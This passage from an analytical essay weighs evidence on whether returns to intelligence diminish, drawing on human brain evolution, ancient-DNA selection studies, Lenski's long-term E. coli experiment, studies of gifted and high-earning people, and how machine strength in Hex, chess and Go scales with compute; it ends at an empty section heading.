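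Yudkowsky had set out both sides of much of the same dispute in 2013. One reply is that culture needs a capable brain to carry it. If chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. But the ability to accumulate knowledge may be a threshold that a species can cross only once. He imagines civilisations whose success depends on how much knowledge they accumulate. A thousand people who pass on 1 per cent of what they know might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, but even a thousand who pass on everything might lose to a hundred million who pass on 1 per cent. Most of the benefit would then have come from the first 1 per cent, and better communication would never again bring such a large gain.

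People may not be near the end of that process. We pass on skills through years of speech, writing and practice, whereas an AI system can copy a skill directly. The printing press also seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, which is hard to explain if there was only a single threshold that our ancestors crossed long ago.

Gains in generality might also stop at the human level. People can grasp ideas that chimpanzees apparently cannot represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven. But in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a mind at the human level can already think about anything thinkable, so no mind could be more general. Even if that were true, a mind could still think much faster than people do, hold much more in mind at once and make far fewer mistakes.

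The objection from culture is strong against using technology to measure how much better our brains are, because people learned from one another how to make stone tools and campfires, just as they did with moon rockets. This removes much of Yudkowsky's case that hominin minds improved in a straight line. But the objection does not apply to the growth of the brain itself, which had been under way for millions of years before farming or writing. Brains use a lot of energy, so selection would not have kept enlarging them unless individuals benefited, even if the benefit was mostly a better capacity to learn from others.

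### Lucky ancestors

Any species that asks how intelligence evolved must come from a lineage in which it did. This would be true even if intelligence were extremely hard to evolve and failed to appear on almost every planet, so the record on Earth might make its evolution look much easier than it is.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012, building on earlier work by Hanson. Yudkowsky explains their result with an example. Many people each have five hours to pick five locks. Some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so hardly anyone finishes. Among those who do, the hundred-hour locks took no longer on average than the ten-hour ones, because anyone who was slow on any lock ran out of time. The successful lockpickers therefore cannot tell from their own times which locks were hardest. They can expect to have opened the hard locks at fairly even intervals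 over the five hours.

If our history contained a few very improbable steps, they should be spread over billions of years. Suppose there were five, scattered at random over five billion years. The chance that any given gap between them lasted less than five million years is only about 0.5 per cent. The change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is therefore unlikely to have been one of these steps, because it happened too quickly. The origin of life or of complex cells is a better candidate. Yudkowsky concludes that luck may well have helped our ancestors to reach the level of a mouse, but that progress from there to humans was probably about as smooth as it looks.

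A fluke is therefore unlikely to explain the steep stretch. A more ordinary selection effect still matters, though, because whichever species first became able to study evolution would find unusually rapid brain growth in its own past. Chimpanzees descend from the same ancestor as us and have been evolving for just as long, yet their brains have grown far less. Our lineage shows what happened when conditions favoured intelligence for millions of years, so it is a better guide to what happens when something pushes consistently for intelligence, as engineers do, than to what evolution usually does.

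Yudkowsky expects each stage in developing intelligence to be easier for engineers than it was for natural selection. Selection cannot plan ahead, and it has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because a partial wheel is no use to an animal. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to produce the mind of *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to reach *Homo sapiens*, so he would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build a machine equal to the first and another 90 to reach the second. This assumes that machines develop in roughly the same order as animals did. A system that can write software before it can fold laundry has developed in a different order, so the relative difficulty of the stages need not carry over.

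### Selection in recent millennia

Human brains did not keep growing up to the present. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people living today, and some people have much larger heads than average without obvious harm to their mothers during childbirth. Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution. Either greater ability stopped increasing the number of offspring as much, or larger brains stopped adding as much ability.

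Anthropologists disagree about whether human brains have shrunk. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that the average human brain became smaller about 3,000 years ago, and suggested that people in complex societies could rely more on the group's knowledge. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no decline. Even a real decline would not show that people had become less intelligent, because a better-organised brain can do the same work with less tissue.

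Ancient DNA lets researchers look for selection on thinking without relying on skull size. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 modern people. For each genetic variant, they tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict how common the variant was, beyond what ancestry predicted. They then combined many variants into polygenic scores, which add up the small effects that variants have on a trait in people alive today.

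The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores for household income and years of schooling rose too. The changes involved so many variants that the researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome before the signals disappeared. They found no sign of selection on the variants linked to brain volume.

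The rise of 0.74 standard deviations is measured on the scale of the genetic score, which predicts only part of the variation in test results, so it should not be converted to 11 IQ points. If the score predicted a tenth of that variation, the rise would correspond to about 3.5 points, and only if the variants had the same effects in a Bronze Age village as they do in a modern city.

Errors in the correction for ancestry could also create false trends. Akbari and colleagues therefore repeated the test for years of schooling using genetic effects measured in East Asia, where such errors should not correlate with European history, and found the trend again. A test within families, which also avoids the problem, gave weaker support. But the researchers warn that nobody can say which trait selection was acting on. Preliterate societies had no intelligence tests or household incomes, and many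 of the variants also lower the risk of diabetes.

*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports a partly similar result from 3,244 West Eurasians who lived between about 18,800 and 150 years ago. Genetic scores for general cognition rose substantially over that period, while a score built from language-related variants in one set of genome regions stayed level.

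If the trends do reflect selection on thinking, people had not run out of useful genetic variation when their brains stopped growing. In the larger study, the rise in the cognitive scores mostly ended about 2,000 years ago. People still differ in these variants, so a change in what selection favoured explains the end of the rise better than a lack of variation does. Over the past century in Iceland, selection has favoured lower genetic scores for schooling.

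None of this evidence covers the period that matters most for the argument, between one and two million years ago. In *10,000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*, Whalen quotes David Reich, a geneticist who worked on the larger study, who called that time "the most important period in human evolution" and said that ancient DNA cannot be used to study it.

### Why brains stopped growing, and whether machines must

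Evolution stops enlarging an animal's brain when another gram would do the animal as much harm as good. Large brains have considerable drawbacks, one of which is that a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to explain why we never see people with heads three times the normal size, even if such heads would make them superintelligent. But some healthy people have large heads, which suggests that the pelvis did not tightly limit head size in the average person, so childbirth is probably only part of the explanation.

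Energy is another part. A brain needs fuel constantly, even in famine, and a growing child has to eat enough to supply it. Mutation may be a third. Every child carries several dozen new mutations, and an organ that depends on more genes can go wrong in more ways. Selection removes damaging mutations slowly, so a very complicated brain could pick up faults about as fast as evolution improved it.

Some of these constraints don't apply to machines. A birth canal doesn't limit their size, and programs can be copied exactly. Machines do need energy, but their builders can buy more of it.

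In the square-root case above, cutting the biological burden of each unit of brain to a tenth raises the best size a hundredfold and the benefit tenfold. In the logarithmic case, the best size rises only tenfold and the benefit rises by a fixed amount. The point at which human brains stopped growing therefore shows where the burden of more brain matched the benefit of more thinking, but not how much thinking would have improved under a lighter burden, which depends on the shape of the benefit curve beyond the sizes human brains reached.

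### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

Biologists can't rerun hominin evolution, but they have measured how other populations respond to very long selection. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample of each population, so they can later thaw the ancestors and grow them in the same flask as their descendants. They measure fitness as the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestors'.

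After 50,000 generations, the bacteria were growing about 70 per cent faster than their ancestor in such contests, and the gains had slowed markedly. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues asked whether they were approaching a ceiling. They fitted two formulas for fitness, *w*, after *t* generations:

- a hyperbola, *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4,431), which can never exceed about 1.70
- a power law, *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095, which slows down for ever but has no limit

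| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1 million | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| 10 million | 1.70 | 2.80 |

The power law and the hyperbola are close together over the period observed so far but far apart later. The power law fitted the data better. When both curves were fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later gains accurately, while the hyperbola underestimated them.

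Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested both formulas on generations not used to fit them. They ran more than 1,100 new contests with nine of the bacterial populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1 per cent, slightly more than the 3.9 per cent predicted by the power law and far more than the 1.3 per cent predicted by the hyperbola. All nine populations were still improving.

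The bacteria's fitness showed no visible ceiling, but further gains took many more generations. Under the fitted power law, the bacteria would need about 286,000 generations to double their ancestor's fitness and more than 400 million to double it again. Several populations evolved higher mutation rates, which amounts to more optimisation pressure per generation, and improved faster than the rest, but the overall slowdown was still severe.

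The cause of the slowdown is less certain. Wiser's team built a model in which a helpful mutation does less for bacteria that are already fit, and in which rival mutations compete with one another. The model produces a power law, but *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve on its own barely distinguishes between competing explanations. Some models produce the same slowdown even though their mutations do not directly affect one another.

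The researchers' choice of scale might also have affected their results. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compared fitness per generation, which Lenski's group uses, with fitness per daily cycle of growth. In a simulated population, fitness per cycle levelled off early while fitness per generation kept rising. In the real bacteria, the long-term trend was the same on both measures, but the twelve populations ranked differently on them at almost every point in time.

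The bacteria in the flask faced the same simple task every day and their gains shrank, while hominin brains grew at an increasing rate in a world that their own cleverness kept making more demanding. Diminishing returns on a fixed task can coexist with continued rapid growth when the range of worthwhile tasks keeps expanding. Because bacteria don't think, the experiment can't be used to estimate the returns to intelligence.

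One of the twelve populations gained a new source of food. The liquid in the flasks had always contained citrate, a chemical that the ancestor could not eat under those conditions. After tens of thousands of generations, this population evolved the ability to feed on it, and none of the others has done so. Lenski's team had to leave this population out of the later contests because the standard test could no longer measure its fitness.

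## Whether higher ability keeps paying among people

Human brains are nearly alike in size and layout, yet people differ greatly in what they achieve. Some researchers infer that small changes in a mind bring large gains. Yudkowsky draws a scale of minds on which the village idiot and Einstein are close together, far above the chimpanzee. If those two brains differ so little, a modest further change might produce a mind well beyond Einstein's.

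AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects figures on how much achievement varies. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones, who were the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. It isn't clear how much of this variation comes from general ability rather than training or character.

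Shockley himself explained how researchers' output could differ greatly without a tenfold difference between their minds. Publishing a paper takes several separate abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and writing it up. Advantages in these abilities multiply, so a researcher who is 50 per cent better at each of eight will publish about 25 times as much.

AI Impacts nevertheless thinks we can infer very little from variation among people. People carry different numbers of harmful mutations, and if some of these affect thinking, ability will vary even if a healthy brain is hard to improve. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean that you could improve it by adding one. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

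This is a strong reply. Variation of this kind shows how much a fault lowers ability, which may be quite different from how much an improvement would raise it. It does suggest that a person could be a little more able than the best so far, since everyone is born with some harmful mutations and a brain without them might do better, though nobody knows how much better.

### Within the top one per cent

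Comparing people can show whether those who are already very able still benefit from more ability. This is a more modest question, and it concerns the effects of ability, not the effort needed to produce it. But if extra ability stopped helping at an IQ of 120, it would be harder to believe that superhuman ability would help much.

Many people think higher intelligence stops helping beyond some point. *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* describes one version of this view, in which high intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for high creativity, so further intelligence makes no difference above a threshold, often set at an IQ of 120.

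The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, provides the best evidence against a threshold. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes how it has followed more than 5,000 people, most of whom joined at about 12 or 13. Very able children all score near the maximum on ordinary school tests, so the researchers used the SAT, an American college entrance exam for students four or five years older. About 1 child in 200 can score at least 500 on its mathematical or verbal half at 12 or 13, and 30 per cent of the participants who did so later earned a doctorate (including degrees in law and medicine). About 1 in 10,000 can score at least 700, and 50 per cent of the participants who did so earned a doctorate, compared with about 1 per cent of the general population.

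Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, divided more than 2,300 people in the top 1 per cent into quarters by their SAT scores at 13 and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. RIOT IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests, gives the odds ratios between the top and bottom quarters on its page *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*.

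| Achievement | Odds in the top quarter, as a multiple of the bottom quarter |
|---|---|
| Doctorate | 3.56 |
| Patent | 3.01 |
| Income in the top 5 per cent | 2.31 |
| Scholarly or literary publication | 4.55 to 4.97 |

The company presents these figures as how many times "more likely" each achievement was, which slightly exaggerates the differences. The shares holding patents were 13.2 and 4.8 per cent, so people in the top quarter were 2.75 times as likely to hold one.

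Higher scorers might have done better simply because their scores got them further in education. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, checked this by grouping 1,586 participants from the top 1 per cent by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Within each group, people with higher early mathematics scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

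The pattern is harder to see at the very top. Of 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on either half of the SAT, 15 per cent held a patent about three decades later. In a similar group of 259 from a programme at Duke University, 9 per cent did. Each figure has a standard error of two percentage points, so neither group clearly beat the 13.2 per cent in the top quarter of the top 1 per cent. But patents are a poor test of a plateau in these groups, because many members had qualified through their verbal scores, and a gifted writer has little reason to file a patent. According to *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and their pattern of abilities predicts the field.

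Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier studies found thresholds because their designs were poorly suited to detecting anything else. To avoid this, a study needs a test hard enough to distinguish among the very able, a large sample, achievements that are rare or open-ended, and many years between the test and the outcome. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* notes that one meta-analysis of ability and creativity left out gifted samples.

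### Straight lines across whole populations

Participants in talent searches are not typical even of clever children. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) used samples meant to represent the general population. They tested whether a straight line or a curve better described how ability in youth predicted education, work, health and social life, using data on 48,558 people from four long-running studies in the United States and Britain.

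Most outcomes either improved roughly in a straight line as ability rose or had almost no connection with it. On average, ability accounted for between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variation, depending on the kind of outcome. Nearly all the departures from a straight line were too small to matter in practice. This is good evidence against the popular belief that ability stops helping, or starts to do harm, at an IQ of 100 or 120.

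It is weaker evidence about exceptional people, because a representative sample of that size should contain about 66 people with an IQ above 145 and only about five at the 1-in-10,000 level, even if the tests could identify them. The straight lines also depend on the IQ scale, because test designers convert people's ranks into scores that form a bell curve.

### Top earners in Sweden and Finland

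The most striking evidence for a plateau comes from *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), which matched the conscription test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Ability and pay rose together over most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay.

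Keuschnigg and colleagues sorted men by wage and then averaged their ability, whereas the talent searches sorted people by ability and then counted their achievements. The two methods can give different impressions of the same population. Suppose that 1,000 exceptionally able men each have a 20 per cent chance of a top job, and that 100,000 moderately able men each have a 1 per cent chance. The exceptional men are twenty times as likely to get a top job, but they hold only 200 of the 1,200 top jobs. The average man in a top job is therefore only moderately able, even though exceptional ability greatly improves a man's chance of getting one.

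Luck can even make average ability fall at the very top. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the Swedish result with a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, in which each success makes the next one more likely. The most skilled people succeed at nearly everything, so a lucky start helps them little. It helps moderately skilled people much more, and they are so numerous that the lucky ones fill most of the top places. In an announcement from the University of Amsterdam (2023), one of the Swedish study's researchers said that luck probably played a major role, along with social background.

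The plateau may not exist outside Sweden. The economist Marko Terviö repeated the exercise with Finnish conscripts in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) and found curves very similar to the Swedish ones for the bottom 90 per cent of earners. But in the top tenth, where the Swedish curve went flat, the Finnish one became steeper. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile of test scores. The average test percentile rose to about 68 at the 90th percentile of earnings and to 80 in the top 1 per cent.

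*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) then extended the comparison to Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes the main findings. The top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation above median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation above the bottom 1 per cent. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any top earners had the lowest scores.

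Terviö could not explain why Sweden differed. Swedish top earners may have taken more of their income as capital gains, which wage records miss, or may have put less effort into the army's test. A low test ceiling is an unlikely explanation. Although the Swedish army sorts scores into only nine bands, the plateau lies well below the top band, and the Finnish curve still steepens when Terviö uses the same kind of bands.

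The Finnish and Norwegian results are good evidence against a general plateau, but they do not show that returns to ability increase. If ability and earnings both followed bell curves and had a straight-line relationship with a correlation of 0.4, the top 1 per cent of earners would score slightly more than one standard deviation above the median, much as they do in the real data. A graph against rank would also steepen near the top, because percentiles on a bell curve are further apart there. The gap between the 98th and 99th percentiles is about eleven times the gap between the 50th and 51st.

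Pay is a poor measure of what ability produces. A client with a fortune at stake may pay far more for a lawyer who is only slightly better, so a small difference in skill can produce a large difference in pay. Inventions are probably a better guide to useful work, although patents differ greatly in value. Terviö cites a Finnish study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

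### What larger brains add

AI Impacts suggests looking for what makes some people smarter than others. If spending more energy on thinking made people much smarter, for example, we would have reason to expect large gains from building bigger minds. The closest available evidence comes from brain scans. In 2015 the psychologist Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled results from more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, which means brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

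The standard deviation of brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average, so a brain 10 per cent larger than average goes with about 3.6 extra IQ points. Extending this relationship in a straight line to a brain of twice the normal size gives an IQ of only 136. Extending it down to a brain a quarter of the size of ours, like a chimpanzee's, gives an IQ of about 73. But people with an IQ of 73 can hold a conversation and usually learn to read, and chimpanzees can do neither, so the line fails badly.

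The correlation between brain size and intelligence among people can't show whether a much larger brain, with a design to suit it, would be slightly or vastly more capable than ours. People with larger and smaller brains share the same basic design, whereas hominin brains changed in how they worked as they grew over millions of years. It is also uncertain how much of the correlation comes from size itself. A fault in development could make a brain both smaller and less able, in which case enlarging a healthy brain might add nothing.

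The same difficulty affects every comparison between people. The most able groups in these studies begin about 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and probably no one has ever been more than about seven above it. If achievement rises by one unit for every standard deviation of ability and never slows down, it has risen by 3.7 units at 3.7 standard deviations. On a curve that starts at the same slope but can never rise by more than 20 units, it has risen by about 3.4. No study of careers is precise enough to tell those two curves apart, and there is nobody further up the scale to measure.

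## Games in which machines have been measured far past people

Board games let researchers study ability beyond the level of the best human minds, because machines have played several of them far better than people for years. They also allow unusually clean experiments, since a researcher can change a program's computing power while leaving everything else alone, then measure its strength over thousands of games against other programs. Games without chance or hidden information also have a ceiling on skill, because every position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly, and nobody can improve on perfect play.

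### From random moves to perfect play in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. There are no draws, and a bigger board makes a harder game. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program starts with random moves and learns only from playing itself. At each move the program uses its network to search ahead, and the search usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. The network then learns to imitate the search, which makes the next search better.

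The smallest network had one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and rated them by playing them against one another. Elo ratings measure only differences between players, so Jones fixed the scale by assigning a rating of zero to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

For each board size and each amount of training compute, Jones then took the best rating that any network had reached. At first the rating stays flat, at the level of random play. It then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, until it stops at zero, where the best networks play as well as MoHex. Along the slope, the fitted formula is:

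Elo = 510 × log₁₀(compute) − 430 × (board width) − 4,400

Compute here is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under the formula, perfect play takes about 1.6 × 10^16 operations on a 9×9 board and a seventh as many on an 8×8 board.

Tenfold more compute therefore adds about 500 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 18. Measured in odds, returns to compute were slightly increasing until ratings hit the ceiling. Jones had wondered whether ratings would jump when a network learned some key insight, but they rose smoothly.

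In each training run, the network's rating followed an S-shaped curve and leveled off short of perfect play. The best rating kept rising only because larger networks overtook smaller ones. Someone who had trained only one size of network could easily have mistaken its plateau for the best possible play.

When Jones fitted the formula only to small boards, it also accurately predicted the results on bigger ones, and the error shrank exponentially with each board size added to the fit. Perfect play on the 9×9 board took just under three hours of training on one graphics card. If each extra row and column kept multiplying the compute by seven, perfect play on a 19×19 board would take the same card nearly 100,000 years. This extrapolates far beyond the boards Jones tested, but it shows how quickly the compute needed for perfect play can grow as a task gets harder.

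Jones did not rate any people, so we can't tell where they would fall on the line. But the line is straight almost all the way from random to perfect play, so it has no bend at the human level, wherever that is. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a relationship between Elo and compute in Connect Four and Pentago similar to the one in Hex.

### How far chess programs have gone

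Chess has much better data on people. Magnus Carlsen led the world rankings in March 2026 with a rating of 2840, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026), and his peak of 2882 is the highest any person has reached. Stockfish is the strongest well-known program, and Computer Chess Index (2026) rates version 18 at 3665 in games with very long thinking times. If the two scales matched, a lead of 825 points would mean that Carlsen could expect less than one point from a hundred games, or one or two draws. The developers' announcement of Stockfish 19 reports a further gain of up to 44 points.

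Human and program ratings aren't quite on the same scale, because programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs. The Stockfish FAQ says it is almost impossible to rate the program on the human scale, since a person would have to play it long enough to get a few draws and wins. Ratings also depend on the opponents and the starting positions. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and at 3829 in a variant called Chess324.

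Researchers can also measure how one program's strength changes as it searches more or less deeply. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small AlphaZero-style program from random play in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Braun then tested it against Stockfish 13, whose strength at various search limits was already known. The last column gives the share of games the program drew against Stockfish at the search limit where the two were most closely matched.

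| Searches per move | Rating | Gain from ten times more search | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | | 18% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 44% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 56% |

Other programs show the same decline. In a test posted in the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, Komodo gained 144 points from the first doubling of its thinking time and 51 from the eighth. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, a later version, Komodo Dragon, gained 55 points when its time rose from one second to two, and 34 when it rose from eight to sixteen.

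In Braun's table, the gain drops most sharply just above the rating of the best people. The share of draws rises at about the same point, and that alone would make the gains look smaller, so the drop doesn't show that returns collapse once a program passes the human level.

### What draws do to the scale

Elo counts a draw as half a win. If two players draw a fraction *d* of their games and the stronger one wins the rest, the stronger player scores 1 − *d*/2 per game on average, and its measured lead is 400 × log₁₀((2 − *d*)/*d*) points. The lead is 191 points if 50 per cent of the games are draws, 70 at 80 per cent, and 17 at 95 per cent.

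In correspondence chess, players have days or weeks for each move and may usually consult programs. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, found that about 95 per cent of games between the top players end in a draw. Their ratings had stagnated as a result, and in 2023 the sport's federation adopted a rating system Glickman designed, which accounts for draws becoming more common as players get stronger.

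The Stockfish developers' wiki page *Useful data* reports a test in which they played version 17 against version 14 at two speeds. They used each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game.

| Version 17 against version 14 | Games of about 10 seconds a side | Games of about 60 seconds a side |
|---|---|---|
| Elo lead from balanced openings | 108 | 72 |
| Elo lead from openings that favour one side | 165 | 164 |
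| Pairs of games won for each pair lost (balanced openings) | 31 | 103 |
| Thinking time version 14 needs to draw level | 6 times as much | 16 times as much |

With balanced openings, the newer program's Elo lead appears to shrink by a third when both programs have more time, because 62 per cent of the pairs of games then finish level. The newer program still hardly ever loses a pair at the slower speed, and the older one needs far more extra time to catch up. The lead stays the same with lopsided openings, which produce fewer draws.

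Some of the apparent diminishing returns in chess therefore come from the rating system, but I doubt that all of them do. Hex has no draws, yet Jones still found an S-shaped curve when giving a trained network more and more search. Looking further ahead with the same judgement seems to have diminishing returns of its own, which better judgement can postpone.

### The rating of perfect play

Nobody knows what rating a perfect chess player would have, but one estimate is 3571. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) used a program to measure how far players' moves fell short of the best ones. Ratings fell in a nearly straight line as the average error grew, and the estimate comes from extending that line to zero error. A rough check gives a similar figure of 3598. If a player rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, that player scores 1 per cent, so the opponent's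 rating can't be more than 798 points higher.

The weakness of Regan's method is that it counts only the errors that Rybka 3 detected, and today's programs would beat Rybka 3 easily. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, the journalist Frederic Friedel (2026) puts the limit at about 4000, reasoning that chess is a draw with best play, so a strong enough player can always draw. A reader replied with an estimate of 3700 to 3800, based on how fast draws become more common as programs improve. In the *Doubling of time control* discussion, Kai Laskos guessed that extra time would stop helping Komodo at about the same level, but he later withdrew some of the more general claims behind such guesses. Regan has since written, in the thread *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, that two common indicators of the limit give "wildly different answers".

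In a drawn chess position, many moves keep the draw, but some set harder problems for a fallible opponent than others. Two players who never made a theoretical mistake could therefore score quite differently against the same grandmaster.

Even so, chess shows that the best people can be far from the limit of a task they have studied hard. People have played it seriously for centuries, with strong incentives and a large literature, and there was still room for at least 700 more rating points. The estimates suggest that most of the room for improvement visible on this scale is now gone, but the figures come from different rating pools, so we can't use them to work out how much is left.

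### Two or three stones in Go

Go players measure a gap in strength differently, by handicap. The handicap is the number of extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start to make the game even.

In January 2018 the Chinese Go program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, after giving him a two-stone handicap. Lee Sedol, a former world champion, ended his professional career in December 2019 with three games against the Korean program HanDol. He won the first with a two-stone handicap, lost the second without one, and lost the third with two stones again. Strong players usually put the gap between top professionals and the best programs at two or three stones.

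Measured in handicap stones, machines have gone past the best people at Go by less than a tenth of the distance between a beginner and a very strong amateur. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) describes a scale of ranks running from 30 kyu for a beginner to 7 dan for a very strong amateur, with professionals above that. By convention, each amateur rank is worth about one stone, so the amateur scale covers about 36 stones.

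But without a handicap a professional has almost no chance. One stone matters far more between strong players than between beginners, because strong players rarely waste an advantage and beginners throw away much larger ones in every game. Even a perfect player could give a professional only a limited number of stones and still win. Nobody knows that number, so we can't tell from the handicap whether the programs are close to the limit.

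### Decades to cross the human range

AI Impacts has collected dates for how long machines took to get from modest human play to the top.

| Game | Early milestone | Late milestone | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner's level, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | A challenge for a good amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | 42 |
| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Beat the top-ranked player, 2017 | At least 30 |

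AI Impacts takes these long times as evidence against Yudkowsky's view that the village idiot and Einstein are close together in intelligence. It adds that most of its examples are board games and that other tasks may differ. For instance, it found that programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at sorting photographs by their contents.

However, the time chess programs took to improve is a poor measure of how much they improved. Researchers spent most of those 49 years inventing methods and waiting for faster computers. Once the methods existed, Braun's program went from random moves to well above the best human rating in under three days of training.

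The dates are more useful for checking whether progress slowed at the human level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates the best program at about 800 in 1957, 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in 2020. The top rating therefore rose by 43 points a year before machines overtook people and 47 a year afterwards. However, the 1957 figure has no clear source. The 2006 and 2020 figures come from a Swedish list that began in 1984, when its best program was rated 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. From 1984 to 2006 the top rating rose by 58 points a year, so progress may have slowed a little after 2006.

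Neither comparison shows improvement stopping. Any slowdown was mild, and draws would have produced some of it even if the programs had kept improving at the same rate. In Go, the version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie in May 2017 lost 89 of 100 games to a successor that DeepMind revealed that October. That is a gain of about 360 Elo points immediately above the best human play, though beating a closely related program may exaggerate the improvement against other opponents.

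Gains in chess have since become smaller, at least in the slowest games. Between September 2020 and January 2026, Stockfish gained 227 points on the Computer Chess Index at short time limits, but only 135 at very long ones, where programs play best and draw most often.

The steady rise in ratings also required rapidly growing inputs. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of Stockfish at different speeds and attributed 30 to 50 per cent of recent progress to faster computers and the rest to better programs. Computers became exponentially faster over the period, so a steady rise in Elo is what we would expect from Jones's line in Hex.

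### Losing to a bad player

A Go program can be far stronger than any human champion and still lose to an opponent that plays badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained opponents purely to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading free Go program. These opponents won by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudged. Many professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but apparently none had exploited the flaw. After Wang's team published it, people could learn to exploit it and win themselves.

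*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) later tested three ways to repair the weakness, including repeated training against new attackers and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers could beat every defended program.

Elo puts players in a single order, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. These results don't fit that order, because an amateur who knows the trick beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat the amateur. A rating measures how a player does against the opponents it normally meets and is a poor guide to its worst case. Jones had the same concern about Hex and re-rated every snapshot using games against a single top player. The curves kept their shape, with a slope of 600 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 510, so the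 main result holds.

The attacks are a good reason not to trust a superhuman system with something important merely because its average performance is superb. They also prove that the best Go programs were well short of perfect play, because no trick works against a perfect player. The programs still had plenty to learn above the human level, even if ordinary matches had stopped showing it.

### Practice without limit

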